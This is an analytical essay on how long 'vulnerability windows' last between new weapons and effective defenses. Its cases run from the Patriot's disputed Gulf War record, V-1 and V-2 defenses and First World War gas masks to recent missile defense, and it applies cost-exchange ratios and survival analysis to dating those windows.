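Even the fielding date is arguable, as the history of the Patriot missile shows. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) recounted that history to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The Army first deployed the Patriot in 1985, in Germany, to shoot down aircraft. An upgrade completed in 1988 let a battery defend itself against ballistic missiles but not destroy their warheads. A second upgrade added a faster fuse and a warhead with larger fragments. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August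 1990, the Army had three of these newest missiles. The Patriot also could not engage Iraq's long-range Scud, because the Scud flew faster than the Soviet missiles the designers had planned for. Engineers changed the software in less than a week, and emergency production supplied every unit with the newest missiles by the first engagement in January.

The main dispute is over the Patriot's success rate. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalled that General Norman Schwarzkopf once put the record at 33 out of 33 and that President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The Army later claimed success rates of over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia, over 50 percent in Israel and about 70 percent overall. It counted an engagement as a success if the Patriot destroyed the warhead, disabled it or knocked it off course so that it landed outside the protected area.

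According to Davis, the Army's records could not support those figures. One main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events, and in several cases crews had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. Another was a draft study that assumed the Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked. For Saudi Arabia, the study relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days there and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after people had filled in the crater.

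In April 1992 the Army lowered its claims for the Patriot's success rate to 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, these figures counted Scuds that the Patriot had hit but not necessarily destroyed. The Army had high confidence in the destruction of only 25 percent of the warheads.

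The GAO then checked the high-confidence cases. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a September review with the same main title as the earlier testimony, reports strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements. Such evidence included, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showing debris and a dramatic slowing of the Scud. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data that put the Patriot close to its target. Nine percent of the 47 threatening Scuds is about four missiles.

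The GAO's 9 percent is the share of engagements for which there was good proof that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead. Nobody had collected such proof systematically, so other Patriots may have destroyed warheads without leaving good evidence. People often quote the figure as the Patriot's success rate, and the House committee came close to doing so when it wrote that a strong case could be made for it.

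Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used television footage instead. In more than 140 tapes, he found 31 visible interception attempts, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). He classed 24 as clear misses, and in the other seven the fireball covered the target. He thought two or possibly three of those seven were hits, but he saw no sign that any warhead had been destroyed, and after two of the hits there was an explosion on the ground. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) presents the full analysis.

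The main objection was that ordinary television records too few frames per second. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Patriot at the hearings, pointed out that a Scud at full speed travels 35 meters between one frame and the next, so even a perfect interception can look like a late explosion behind the target. Experts whom the GAO consulted added that nobody can measure a miss distance from a single camera, and that broadcasters may have spliced footage of different engagements together. The GAO concluded that the tapes could not establish how many Scuds the Patriots had hit.

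Postol answered that the median miss was 600 meters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. This is a good reply to the complaint about frame rates, since a 600-meter error would take about 17 frames, but a weaker one to the complaint about single cameras, because the 600 meters is itself estimated from the footage. Postol (1992) also told Congress that his tapes covered only about 30 percent of the engagements.

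Israel's standard was the harshest in one respect, because its assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, even if the Patriot had hit something. Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more, according to an Israeli defense analyst who testified to the House committee.

| Assessment | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
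| Army, original | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the protected area | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| Army, revised | Scud hit, but not necessarily destroyed | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| Army, high confidence | Warhead destroyed | 25% |
| GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead | About 9% |
| Lewis and Postol | Warhead destroyed, on video | No clear case |
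| Israeli officers | Warhead hit, with any ground explosion a failure | One, perhaps two more damaged |

Defenders of the Patriot had one argument that did not depend on the footage or the Army's records. Charles Zraket, a former president of the defense research company MITRE, told the committee that a Scud's 500 to 600 pounds of explosive would flatten most houses, and that inhabited areas had suffered far less of this damage than one would expect from the number of missiles. He reasoned that something must have stopped the warheads. The committee replied that many of the Scuds credited as kills had come down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas, and that some Scuds had broken up or landed as duds when no Patriot had engaged them.

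Years later, a panel of physicists reviewed the whole dispute in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). They found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the videos. Unlike the GAO, the panel thought that the tapes held important information and that the Army should have used them. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) replied in the same journal with *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. Stein worked for Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer.

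On balance, the evidence suggests that the Patriot destroyed few warheads. The Army repeatedly lowered its claimed success rate as people examined it, and the Israelis, who had good reason to want a working defense, were among the least impressed. The exact rate probably can't be determined, because the Patriot batteries had no data recorders and the craters are gone.

A historian using the Army's original score could close the Scud's window in January 1991, five months after the Army had only three suitable missiles. By the Israeli standard, the window was still open when the war ended. The attackers had not given up either, since a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran on February 25, three days before the ceasefire. A dataset could safely list January 1991 as the counter's first use in combat, and give the closing date only as "after February 1991." It would need at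 least three entries for siege artillery: 1500 for the demonstration at Pisa, about 1525 for the first proper bastions, and about 1650 for their general spread.

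## Partial defenses and defenses that cost too much

A closing date is a yes-or-no measure, which suits a defense that arrives all at once, but most defenses improve gradually. The siege artillery window needed three closing dates because new fortifications protected a few cities at first and most others only much later. To choose one of those dates, a historian would have to decide how much protection counts as closing the window.

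An analyst can postpone deciding when the window closed by plotting a success curve, which shows the share of attacks that succeed in each year after a weapon appears. In an invented example, 90 percent of attacks succeed for the first 2 years. A counter then cuts the share to 60 percent, and improvements to it cut the share to 30 percent after 5 years and 10 percent after 9. The window lasted 2 years if it closed with the first counter, 5 years if it closed when fewer than half of attacks succeeded, and 9 years if it closed when fewer than a quarter did.

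The area under the curve measures the vulnerability window's length without a threshold. It is the sum of each period's length multiplied by the share of attacks that succeeded in that period.

| Period | Share of attacks that succeed | Length | Equivalent years of full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–2 | 90% | 2 years | 1.8 |
| Years 2–5 | 60% | 3 years | 1.8 |
| Years 5–9 | 30% | 4 years | 1.2 |
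| Total to year 9 | | 9 years | 4.8 |

If attacks came at a steady rate, the defender suffered as much in these nine years as it would have in 4.8 years with every attack succeeding. The analyst still has to choose an end date, because each further decade at a 10 percent success rate adds another year to that total.

The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A weapon that worked every time for 4.8 years and then never again would get the same score. The shape matters because attackers rarely keep up a steady rate. If this attacker made half of its attacks in the first two years and spread the rest evenly up to year 9, about 66 percent would succeed, compared with 53 percent at a steady rate.

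### How much harm the defender can bear

The right threshold depends on how much harm each successful attack does. Total harm is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the harm per successful attack. Suppose an attacker fires 1,000 conventional missiles, each of which would kill two or three people, and the defense stops 90 percent of them. A few hundred people die instead of a few thousand, and most governments at war would count the defense as a success.

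If the missiles carry nuclear warheads, the same defense lets 100 of them through. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people, so 100 warheads would probably kill millions. Even a defense that stopped 99.9 percent would let one warhead through.

The threshold also depends on what the defense is for. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on shooting down nuclear missiles, began with the hope of a leakproof shield that might replace nuclear deterrence. According to a Reagan-era paper in the archive of the Nautilus Institute (2012), the administration later described the system as less than leakproof but still useful for strengthening deterrence. This change greatly lowered the required performance while SDI was still a research project. A shield that stops half the warheads does little to protect a city but may leave an attacker unsure of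 destroying enough missile silos.

### The flying bomb

The V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless jet aircraft with an explosive warhead. Germany first launched it against London from ramps in northern France on June 13, 1944. Britain had expected the attack, and its guns and fighters were shooting down some V-1s by June 16. If the vulnerability window is measured only to the first successful countermeasure, it lasted three days at most.

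The success curve shows a longer struggle. The figures below come from ibiblio's *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, and cover the bombs that the defenses observed.

| Period in 1944 | Destroyed | Got past the defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Week before July 6 | 41% | 59% |
| July 6–13 | 57% | 43% |
| First week after the guns moved | 50% | 50% |
| Third week of August | 74% | 26% |
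| Following week | 62% | 38% |
| Last days of August | 83% | 17% |

The share of V-1s getting through first fell below half in early July, in the fourth week of the campaign. Two weeks later it was back at half. It didn't fall below a quarter until the last days of August, about eleven weeks after the first launch. A curve can cross a threshold several times, so a historian has to choose between the first crossing and the last. The early July figure also somewhat overstates how well the defenses worked, because Allied bombing of the storage depots had temporarily reduced the number of V-1s they faced.

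The setback in mid-July came from a decision that later proved right. Until then most of the heavy guns stood inland, on the North Downs, where fighters also operated, and the rules often forced the gunners to hold their fire. On July 13 Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defenses, ordered the guns to the coast and gave them their own strip of airspace. He admitted in his despatch in The London Gazette (1948) that in the first six days the guns' gains did not make up for the fighters' losses, so the move would have looked like a mistake after a week.

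The gunners improved quickly after the move. They had destroyed about 10 percent of the bombs they engaged before it. In the weeks that followed they destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 percent, according to Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. New American radar sets and aiming equipment helped, as did the proximity fuze, which made a shell burst when it came near its target. The official history credits the move itself more than any other factor. The effects of the move and the fuze are hard to separate, since shells with the new fuze were too dangerous to fire over inhabited land and gunners could use them freely only at the coast.

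The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of threshold. The counts in the next table are from ibiblio's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the same history.

| Period | Launched | Observed | Destroyed | Reached London | Destroyed, as share of observed | Reached London, as share of launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12–July 15, 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 1,241 | 1,270 | 42% | 29% |
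| July 16–September 5, 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 2,222 | 1,070 | 59% | 23% |
| September 16, 1944–January 14, 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 403 | 66 | 63% | 6% |
| March 3–29, 1945 | 275 | 125 | 91 | 13 | 73% | 5% |

From the start, more than two-thirds of the V-1s launched failed to reach London. But many of those failures had nothing to do with the defenses, because about 2,000 V-1s crashed soon after takeoff. The share of observed bombs destroyed is therefore a better measure of the defense than the share of launched bombs destroyed, though even careful books mix the two. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* puts the share destroyed in March 1945 at 72.8 percent and, a few lines later, at 33.1 percent. The first figure is a share of the bombs observed and the second is a share of those launched.

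V-1s that were shot down could still do harm where they fell. In the first full night and morning of attacks, the defenses brought down 33, but 11 of these fell in built-up London, and within days the guns there stopped firing at them. Bombs that fell in the countryside were much less dangerous. In the Evening Post's *Effectiveness Decreased* (1944), a regional commissioner estimated that ten of them killed one person on average and would have killed 22 in London. On those figures, shooting a bomb down over farmland prevented about 95 percent of the deaths it would have caused in London.

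The curve describes only the places that had defenses. On December 24, 1944, German aircraft flying off the east coast, well north of the main gun line, launched V-1s at Manchester. Thirty crossed the coast, and the defenses destroyed none. Only one hit the city, but the raid killed 37 people. By then London's window was almost closed, partly because Allied armies had captured the launching ramps in France, but Manchester's was open.

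### Gas masks after Ypres

The V-1 barely changed during its main campaign, but the attackers in the gas war kept changing the weapon, so a defense against gas could improve steadily and still fall behind.

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from thousands of cylinders along about four miles of the Allied line. The soldiers there had no masks. The first masks were wet pads. *Prophylaxis against Asphyxiating Gases* (1916) describes one made of cotton wrapped in gauze and soaked in sodium hyposulphite, sodium carbonate and glycerin. It also reports that English officers who took off their masks to give orders suffocated almost immediately. Soldiers later got a hood that covered the whole head. *Poison Gases in Trench Warfare* (1917) describes this hood as a bag with a mica window.

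Chlorine was comparatively simple to defend against. By July 1915 British chemists were trying to design one mask against every gas the Germans might use next, a list that at one point exceeded 70, according to Jones, in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*. They thought hydrogen cyanide and phosgene the most likely. Phosgene was deadlier than chlorine, and its victims often seemed well at first. According to a wartime account on Project Gutenberg, the first counter to phosgene, a helmet, came before the first phosgene attack on British troops, in December 1915, when the Germans used the gas mixed with chlorine.

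It was only a partial counter. Two British medical officers, F. R. Elliott and C. G. Douglas, studied five attacks made with this mixture between December 1915 and August 1916, which caused 4,204 casualties, including 1,008 deaths. In three gas attacks where they compared casualties with the number of men involved, about 4 percent of the men became casualties and fewer than 1 percent died.

The share of casualties who died still varied widely, from 11 percent in the December attack to 46 percent on August 8. The officers blamed the timing of the August attack, since the gas arrived while one group of soldiers was relieving another and the trenches were unusually crowded. Worse masks can't explain the higher share, because masks had if anything improved by then. A success curve based on only a few attacks will fluctuate for reasons like this, so a historian should not assume that every rise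 reflects a better weapon or every fall a better defense.

The small box respirator, which drew air through a container of absorbent chemicals, became standard British equipment in the summer of 1916. After that, German troops released no more gas clouds from cylinders against the British. They continued these attacks on the French until July 1, 1917, when the last one caused 450 casualties, including 136 deaths. If a window closes when attackers give up, the window for gas clouds lasted about 16 months for the British and 26 for the French.

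Later in July 1917 the Germans began firing shells filled with mustard gas, which burned the skin and lingered on the ground. A respirator protected only the face and lungs, and only while a man wore it. In a paper later excerpted in *Wisdom from the past*, three army doctors, Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, reported that 53 of 67 early patients had used their gas helmets. This does not show that the helmets were useless, because men the helmets had saved were not among the patients. When Douglas questioned 384 mustard-gas casualties in March 1918, over 44 percent admitted taking off their masks at intervals during the shelling, and over 43 percent had not worn them at all afterwards. The harm came partly from the equipment's limits and partly from how hard it was to keep wearing it.

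Mustard gas caused about 88 percent of British gas casualties in the First World War but only 67 percent of gas deaths, which implies that a mustard-gas casualty was a little over a quarter as likely to die as a casualty of the other gases. However, survivors took an average of 46 days to recover, according to British records. Defenses against gas would therefore appear to improve in 1917 if measured by deaths per casualty, but to collapse if measured by soldiers put out of action, which is probably the more useful measure for a general who is short of men.

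If each gas is counted as a separate weapon, chlorine had a vulnerability window of weeks or months, phosgene had almost none, and mustard gas still had no adequate defense when the First World War ended. If gas is counted as a single weapon, it had one window that nearly closed in 1916 and reopened a year later. Counting the gases separately suits a chemist designing filters, but counting them as one weapon is closer to what soldiers experienced and to the position of any defender whose enemy can switch methods.

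### Whether the defender can afford it

A defense can work well and still fail because it costs too much. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A value of three means the attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar the defender spends, which is good for the defender. The cost-exchange ratio instead measures how much the defender must spend to offset a given amount of the attacker's spending, so a high ratio is bad for the defender.

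Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, set out the best-known cost test in a Philadelphia speech on February 20, 1985 (State Department, *Editorial Note*). He said missile defenses should be deployed only if they were feasible, could survive an attack on themselves, and were "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The last condition means that adding defense has to cost less than adding the offense it would cancel. Otherwise the attacker can always outbuild the defender.

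"At the margin" means that the test compares the cost of adding to the attack with the cost of countering that addition, leaving out money already spent. Suppose an extra missile costs the attacker $5 million and the defender can stop it with two interceptors at $2 million each. The defense passes, even if its radars and command centers have already cost $10 billion. But if the attacker can add a $100,000 decoy that draws one interceptor, the defender spends $20 for every $1 the attacker spends, and the same defense fails.

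People disagreed about which of these cases SDI resembled. A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called this extreme and argued that cost ratios were no longer a sound objection, because technology and doctrine keep changing. Both had an interest in the answer, and nobody could check it because the system did not exist. But change can also help the attacker, since a defense that passes Nitze's test one year can fail it the next if someone invents a cheap decoy.

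The V-1 provides real costs. A wartime British study, which Air University summarizes, compared the Allies' costs with what Germany spent on the weapon.

| Cost to the Allies | Relative to German spending of 1.00 |
|---|---|
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 |
| Bombing of V-1 targets | 1.88 |
| Fighters | 0.30 |
| Guns, balloons and other static defenses | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.80 |

The total of 3.80 includes damage, which is harm rather than spending on defense, so it is not a cost-exchange ratio. Without the damage the ratio is 2.34, and bombing makes up four-fifths of that. According to the official history, the bombing brought a poor return, although the Allies dropped nearly 98,000 tons on flying-bomb targets, over forty times the weight of explosive that the V-1s had delivered to London by early September. The fighters and static defenses, which won the battle, account for only 0.46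 of the 2.34.

So whether the defense looks expensive or cheap depends on whether the bombing counts. A window should be measured against the defense a country really had, including the waste, although Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption that both sides use their resources as well as possible would favor leaving out most of the bombing. The 0.46 is also too favorable, because the fighters and guns let nearly half the bombs through and the raids on the depots did reduce launches for a while. These figures are all averages, so none of them settles Nitze's question, which depends on the cost of stopping the next bomb.

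A rich defender may be able to afford a cost ratio well above one. Air University points out that the Allies could afford the cost of the V-1 campaign and Germany could not. Suppose a defender has to spend three dollars for each of the attacker's but has five times the attacker's income. The defender then spends 0.6 percent of its income when the attacker spends 1 percent, and 6 percent when the attacker spends 10 percent. It can sustain the defense as long as the ratio of its income to the attacker's is greater than the cost ratio.

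By that reasoning, Nitze's rule was stricter than the United States needed. The American economy was perhaps twice the size of the Soviet one, so the country could have afforded a ratio somewhat above one, though nothing like 50 to 1. But according to Cornell University Press' *The Strategic Concept*, Nitze was also trying to turn Reagan's vision of a world without nuclear weapons into a workable transition from offense to defense. That required convincing the Soviet Union that building more missiles was pointless, which would not work if countering each new missile cost the Americans more than building it cost the Soviets.

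Affordability is probably the better test for dating a window. The defense has to keep working for as long as the attacks continue, at a price the defender can keep paying. Nitze's test is better for predicting whether a rival will try to reopen the window. Neither test shows whether stopping a particular attack is worth the money, which depends on the damage the attack would do. An interceptor that costs ten times as much as a missile can still be worth firing if the missile is heading for a power station.

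### Shelters, dispersal and changed tactics

Changed tactics, shelters and dispersal all count as counters because they reduce harm. The effect of Hill moving the guns showed up in the V-1's success curve, but a curve that counts only hits leaves out the effect of shelters and dispersal. If 60 percent of bombs hit a city both before and after it builds shelters, and the shelters halve deaths per hit, the curve should fall from 60 to 30 percent. Deception also reduces harm without stopping the bombs. Britain misled the Germans about where the V-1s were landing, and those that fell in the wrong place generally did less harm.

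A defense against one weapon can make another more harmful. A cellar protects people from artillery, but gas that is heavier than air sinks into it. The French army told villagers near the front to go upstairs during a gas alarm and shut the windows. Of the 67 mustard-gas patients, 23 had been exposed only in cellars or dugouts and another 23 only in the open. Dugouts probably increased the harm to men who sheltered in them during one attack. A wartime report in *Circulars, Bulletins, and Reports from the C. S. O* attributed many casualties to the dugouts, because men thought they were safe inside and took off their masks.

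Dispersal usually does harm that casualty figures don't show. Suppose bombing cuts a factory's output by 40 percent, and the owners split it into ten small workshops, so that the same raids cut output by only 4 percent. The workshops are less efficient and would produce 15 percent less even without bombing, so total output is still about 18 percent below normal. Dispersal is a useful counter here, but it removes only a little over half of the harm. If the workshops were 40 percent less efficient, dispersing would reduce output more than staying put, even though the bombs themselves would do little damage.

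## Windows that never closed or closed for other reasons

Most of the windows discussed so far closed when a defense arrived, even if historians disagree about the year. Others are still open, or closed because something else removed the danger first. Their lag can't be given as a single number, so a researcher compiling a list of lags will be tempted to leave them out. That would make defenses look quicker than they were, because the omitted windows include some of those that have stayed open longest.

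Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They handle it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. It can use censored cases, those whose waiting time is only partly known.

A window is right-censored if it was still open when last checked, so only a minimum lag is known. It is interval-censored if it closed at an unknown time between two dates, which in military history are often two tests in combat. Israel could not stop the Styx missiles that sank the Eilat in October 1967, but it had an effective defense by October 1973. Because the defense became effective at some point between those dates, the six-year lag is a maximum.

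A competing event is one that ends a window before a defense does, such as the end of the war or a ban on the weapon. In a study of deaths from heart disease, a fatal car accident is a competing event, because the patient can no longer die of heart disease.

### Seven invented windows

Suppose a historian is comparing seven windows. Defenses closed five of them, after 0.5, 1, 3, 10 and 30 years. The end of a war cut off the sixth at 5 years, and the seventh is still open after 80. If the historian drops the two that defenses did not close, the median lag of the other five is 3 years.

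The Kaplan-Meier estimate, published in 1958, uses each window for as long as it is known to have been open. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains the method. Each time a window closes, the historian works out what fraction of the windows that were open just beforehand stayed open, and multiplies the running estimate of the share still open by that fraction.

| Year | Open just before | What happened | Estimated share still open |
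|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | One closed | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| 1 | 6 | One closed | 0.857 × 5/6 = 0.714 |
| 3 | 5 | One closed | 0.714 × 4/5 = 0.571 |
| 5 | 4 | War ended, one cut off | 0.571 |
| 10 | 3 | One closed | 0.571 × 2/3 = 0.381 |
| 30 | 2 | One closed | 0.381 × 1/2 = 0.190 |
| 80 | 1 | One still open | 0.190 |

The share doesn't fall at year 5, because no defense arrived. But the cut-off window leaves the group, so the next closure is one out of three instead of one out of four. This is equivalent to dividing the cut-off window's one-seventh share equally among the three still running, assuming it would have fared as they did.

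The median lag is the time at which the estimated share first drops to half or less. Here it is 10 years, more than three times the figure from the finished windows alone.

The median can't be 3 years. With seven lags, the median is the fourth shortest. Three windows had closed by year 3 and the other four all lasted at least 5 years, so the median must be between 5 and 10 years, however long the window cut off by the war would have lasted. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is at the top of that range and depends heavily on one case. If the ten-year window had lasted 25 years, the estimated median would be 25.

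The mean can't be estimated from these data because it depends on how long the longest window lasts, which is unknown. Up to year 80, the estimated average time open is 23.5 years. If the last window closes in year 81, the mean will be about 23.7 years, but if it closes in year 1,000, the mean will be about 199 years. The median is 10 years in either case, because this window has already lasted longer than that.

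### The V-2

The ballistic missile illustrates all these complications. It climbs under power for a few minutes and then coasts to its target, mostly above the atmosphere and too fast for any fighter to catch. Germany's V-2, a 46-foot rocket with a one-ton warhead, was the first to see combat. According to Hunt's *Lost In Space*, it first flew successfully on October 3, 1942, and its flights from the Netherlands to southern England took just under five minutes.

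The first V-2 to hit London fell on September 8, 1944. *The Long-Range Rocket*, another chapter of the British official history, says that Britain's Vice-Chiefs of Staff had decided two days earlier that they need no longer expect rocket attacks on London, because Allied armies were overrunning the likely launching areas. The Germans launched the rocket from The Hague instead.

Britain never found a way to shoot the V-2 down. General Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, wanted to fill each rocket's path with shell fragments. His staff estimated that about 150 rounds would give a 1 in 50 chance of stopping a rocket. Other advisers put the odds at 1 in 100, and Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, at 1 in 1,000. Even if the guns had engaged all 1,115 rockets that fell on Britain or close offshore, they would have stopped about 22 at the best of these odds and about one at the worst. The Chiefs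 of Staff decided against a trial.

Fighter-bombers attacked the launching areas, but the crews used mobile equipment and could fire from almost any open ground. Two days of raids on a wood in The Hague in February 1945 led to a lull of about two and a half days, but about as many rockets arrived that month as in January.

The last V-2 fell on Britain on March 27, 1945, after the campaign had killed about 2,700 people there. Antwerp had received over half of the roughly 3,200 rockets fired, according to the Buchenwald Memorial's *The Last V2 Rocket*, and the attacks on the city stopped the same day. The launching units then withdrew to Germany, probably mainly because they feared capture.

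London's window lasted 200 days and ended when the Germans lost their launching areas. The Allied advance is better treated as a competing event than as a counter, although it reduced the harm. The armies would have advanced without the V-2, and a defender can hardly plan to rely on conquering the attacker's territory.

Even this kind of ending can be temporary. The Allied airborne landing at Arnhem in September 1944 drove the launching units out of The Hague after only ten days. When the operation failed, they returned, and rockets began hitting London again on October 3. Treating the first pause as the end would give a window of ten days.

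### Interceptors in combat

The Soviet Union destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead in a test in March 1961. If a demonstration is enough to close the window, the lag was less than 17 years. Good evidence from combat came much later. The Patriot's record in 1991 did not settle whether it could reliably stop ballistic missiles. The US Army credited improved Patriots with stopping all nine short-range missiles they engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an encouraging result from a small sample.

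Iran's attacks on Israel were much larger. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles along with cruise missiles and drones, and only about nine of the ballistic missiles hit Israel, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025).

Interception rates for these attacks are hard to calculate. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* estimated that 30 interceptors stopped 15 missiles in the next attack, in October 2024. The success rate was 50 percent if each interceptor had its own target, but 100 percent if the defenders fired two at each missile.

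The interception rate depends on the choice of denominator here, as it did for the V-1. JINSA, an American institute that favors close military ties with Israel, reports that Iran launched 574 missiles in the war of June 2025, that the defenders intercepted 273, and that 49 hit populated areas, infrastructure or bases. The defenders therefore intercepted 48 percent of all the missiles launched, but 85 percent of the 322 that were either intercepted or hit such targets. The other 252 presumably broke down or were heading for places not worth defending.

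The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with a longer campaign. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) reported that defenses intercepted almost 90 percent of about 650 missiles fired at Israel. The attacks killed 24 people there, 22 of them outside bomb shelters, so shelters also helped limit the deaths.

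The aircraft that hunted Iran's launchers were also a counter to its missiles. The Israeli military reported that 70 percent of the launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Fewer missiles in the air at once made interception easier. This differs from the loss of the V-2's launching areas because Iran still held its territory and the defenders were striking its launchers to reduce the attacks.

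However, the share of missiles fired at Israel that hit populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to an average of about 27 percent between March 13 and 22, according to JINSA's *Iran's Evolving Attack Strategy Aims for Interceptor Shortage*. Most of the rise came from cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs at high altitude and leave the inner layers of the defense with too many targets.

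Interceptors were also running short. Park estimated in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors left and about 250 for THAAD, which works at higher altitudes. Breaking Defense cited an Israeli assessment that Iran still had about 1,000 missiles able to reach Israel.

The Patriot, which provided much of the Gulf states' defense, still has critics. Inkstick's *Behind the Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026) describes its history as years of persistent failures. In the Gulf, Iran damaged oil facilities and hit more than 100 targets at American bases, though casualties were fairly low.

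On balance, Israel had an effective defense against conventionally armed missiles by April 2024, although it may not be able to sustain that defense through a long war. The window is therefore interval-censored: it closed at some point between February 1991 and April 2024. Counted from the first V-2 attacks, the lag is between 46 and 80 years. If the nine interceptions of 2003 are accepted as proof, the range narrows to between 46 and 59 years. The simplest way to include such a window in a Kaplan-Meier calculation is to run the calculation twice, with the earliest end date and then the latest.

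These figures treat the whole world as one defender. Israel deployed its first Arrow interceptors, designed to stop ballistic missiles, in 2000. Iran's first missile able to reach Israel entered service in about 2003. If the Arrow would have worked against that missile from the start, Israel never had a window of vulnerability to Iranian missiles. If the Arrow became good enough only just before April 2024, the window lasted about 21 years. No combat between the two countries tested the Arrow in the meantime.

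### Intercontinental missiles

Intercontinental missiles entered service in about 1959, and nobody has yet fielded an effective defense against a large attack with them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that, after more than 65 years of American effort and about $400 billion, no system had been shown to work against realistic intercontinental threats.

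Decoys are one of the main reasons the United States remains vulnerable to ballistic missiles. A warhead from North Korea would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes on its way to the United States. With no air to slow them, light balloons follow the same path as the warhead and can look just like it to radar and infrared sensors. The defender may have to fire at every object. The system that protects the continental United States has 44 interceptors, so a few missiles with good decoys could use them all up.

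The Pentagon's test office rates the system somewhat more highly and says it can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. In 2020 an American ship destroyed a target of intercontinental range, though under very favorable conditions. The physicists considered only attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles, not the larger and more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces, which would be harder still to stop.

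Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, has not changed this yet. Its first stage is due by 2028 and is meant to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on U.S. leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The second stage, with newer technology, is due by 2035, and flight tests of its proposed space-based interceptors begin in 2027.

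The next table shows how the record changes with the definition of the weapon.

| What counts as the weapon | Start | End | Lag | How to code it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ballistic missiles | 1944 | Still open in 2026 | Over 82 years | Right-censored |
| V-2 against London | September 1944 | March 1945 | 200 days | Ended by a competing event |
| Short- and medium-range missiles with conventional warheads | 1944 | 1991–2024 | 46–80 years | Interval-censored |
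| Large nuclear attack with intercontinental missiles | About 1959 | Still open in 2026 | Over 67 years | Right-censored |

Treating all ballistic missiles as one weapon hides a defense that has saved many lives. Separating them by range and warhead is probably better, because intercontinental warheads are much faster, can hide among decoys for longer, and do so much damage that a defense has to be nearly perfect. But a historian could abuse this method to find a closed window within almost any open one, by splitting off the part of the threat that defenders have learned to stop. The historian should therefore decide how to divide the weapons before looking at which defenses worked.

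### Why a treaty is not like a patient moving away

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that whatever cuts a case off is unrelated to how long that case would otherwise have lasted (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004, *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*). This is reasonable for a patient who leaves a trial because of a new job in another city, but much less so for one who leaves because the illness is getting worse.

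The V-2 shows how badly the assumption can fail. If the historian adds it to the seven invented windows as an ordinary censored case, cut off at 200 days, the method gives it a 56 percent chance of having closed within ten years. Yet for at least 46 years there was no convincing evidence from combat that any defense against ballistic missiles worked. The war's end was unrelated to how hard the V-2 was to stop, but the V-2 was much harder to stop than most of the weapons in the comparison.

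Governments rely on deterrence, the threat of retaliation, largely because they doubt that they can stop the attack, so the windows they manage this way tend to be the hardest to close. Treating these windows as ordinary censored cases, as if the cutoff were unrelated to the difficulty of closing them, would make the typical lag look too short. Deterrence also leaves the missiles in place and ready to fire, so a historian interested in defenses should code the intercontinental missile window as still open instead of ending it when deterrence took hold.

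The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a stranger case because it restrained the defense. From 1972 to 2002, it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, only limited defenses against intercontinental missiles. A historian who stopped measuring the window in 1972, after 13 years, would assume that it would have closed like the others without the treaty. But the window is still open 24 years after the treaty ended.

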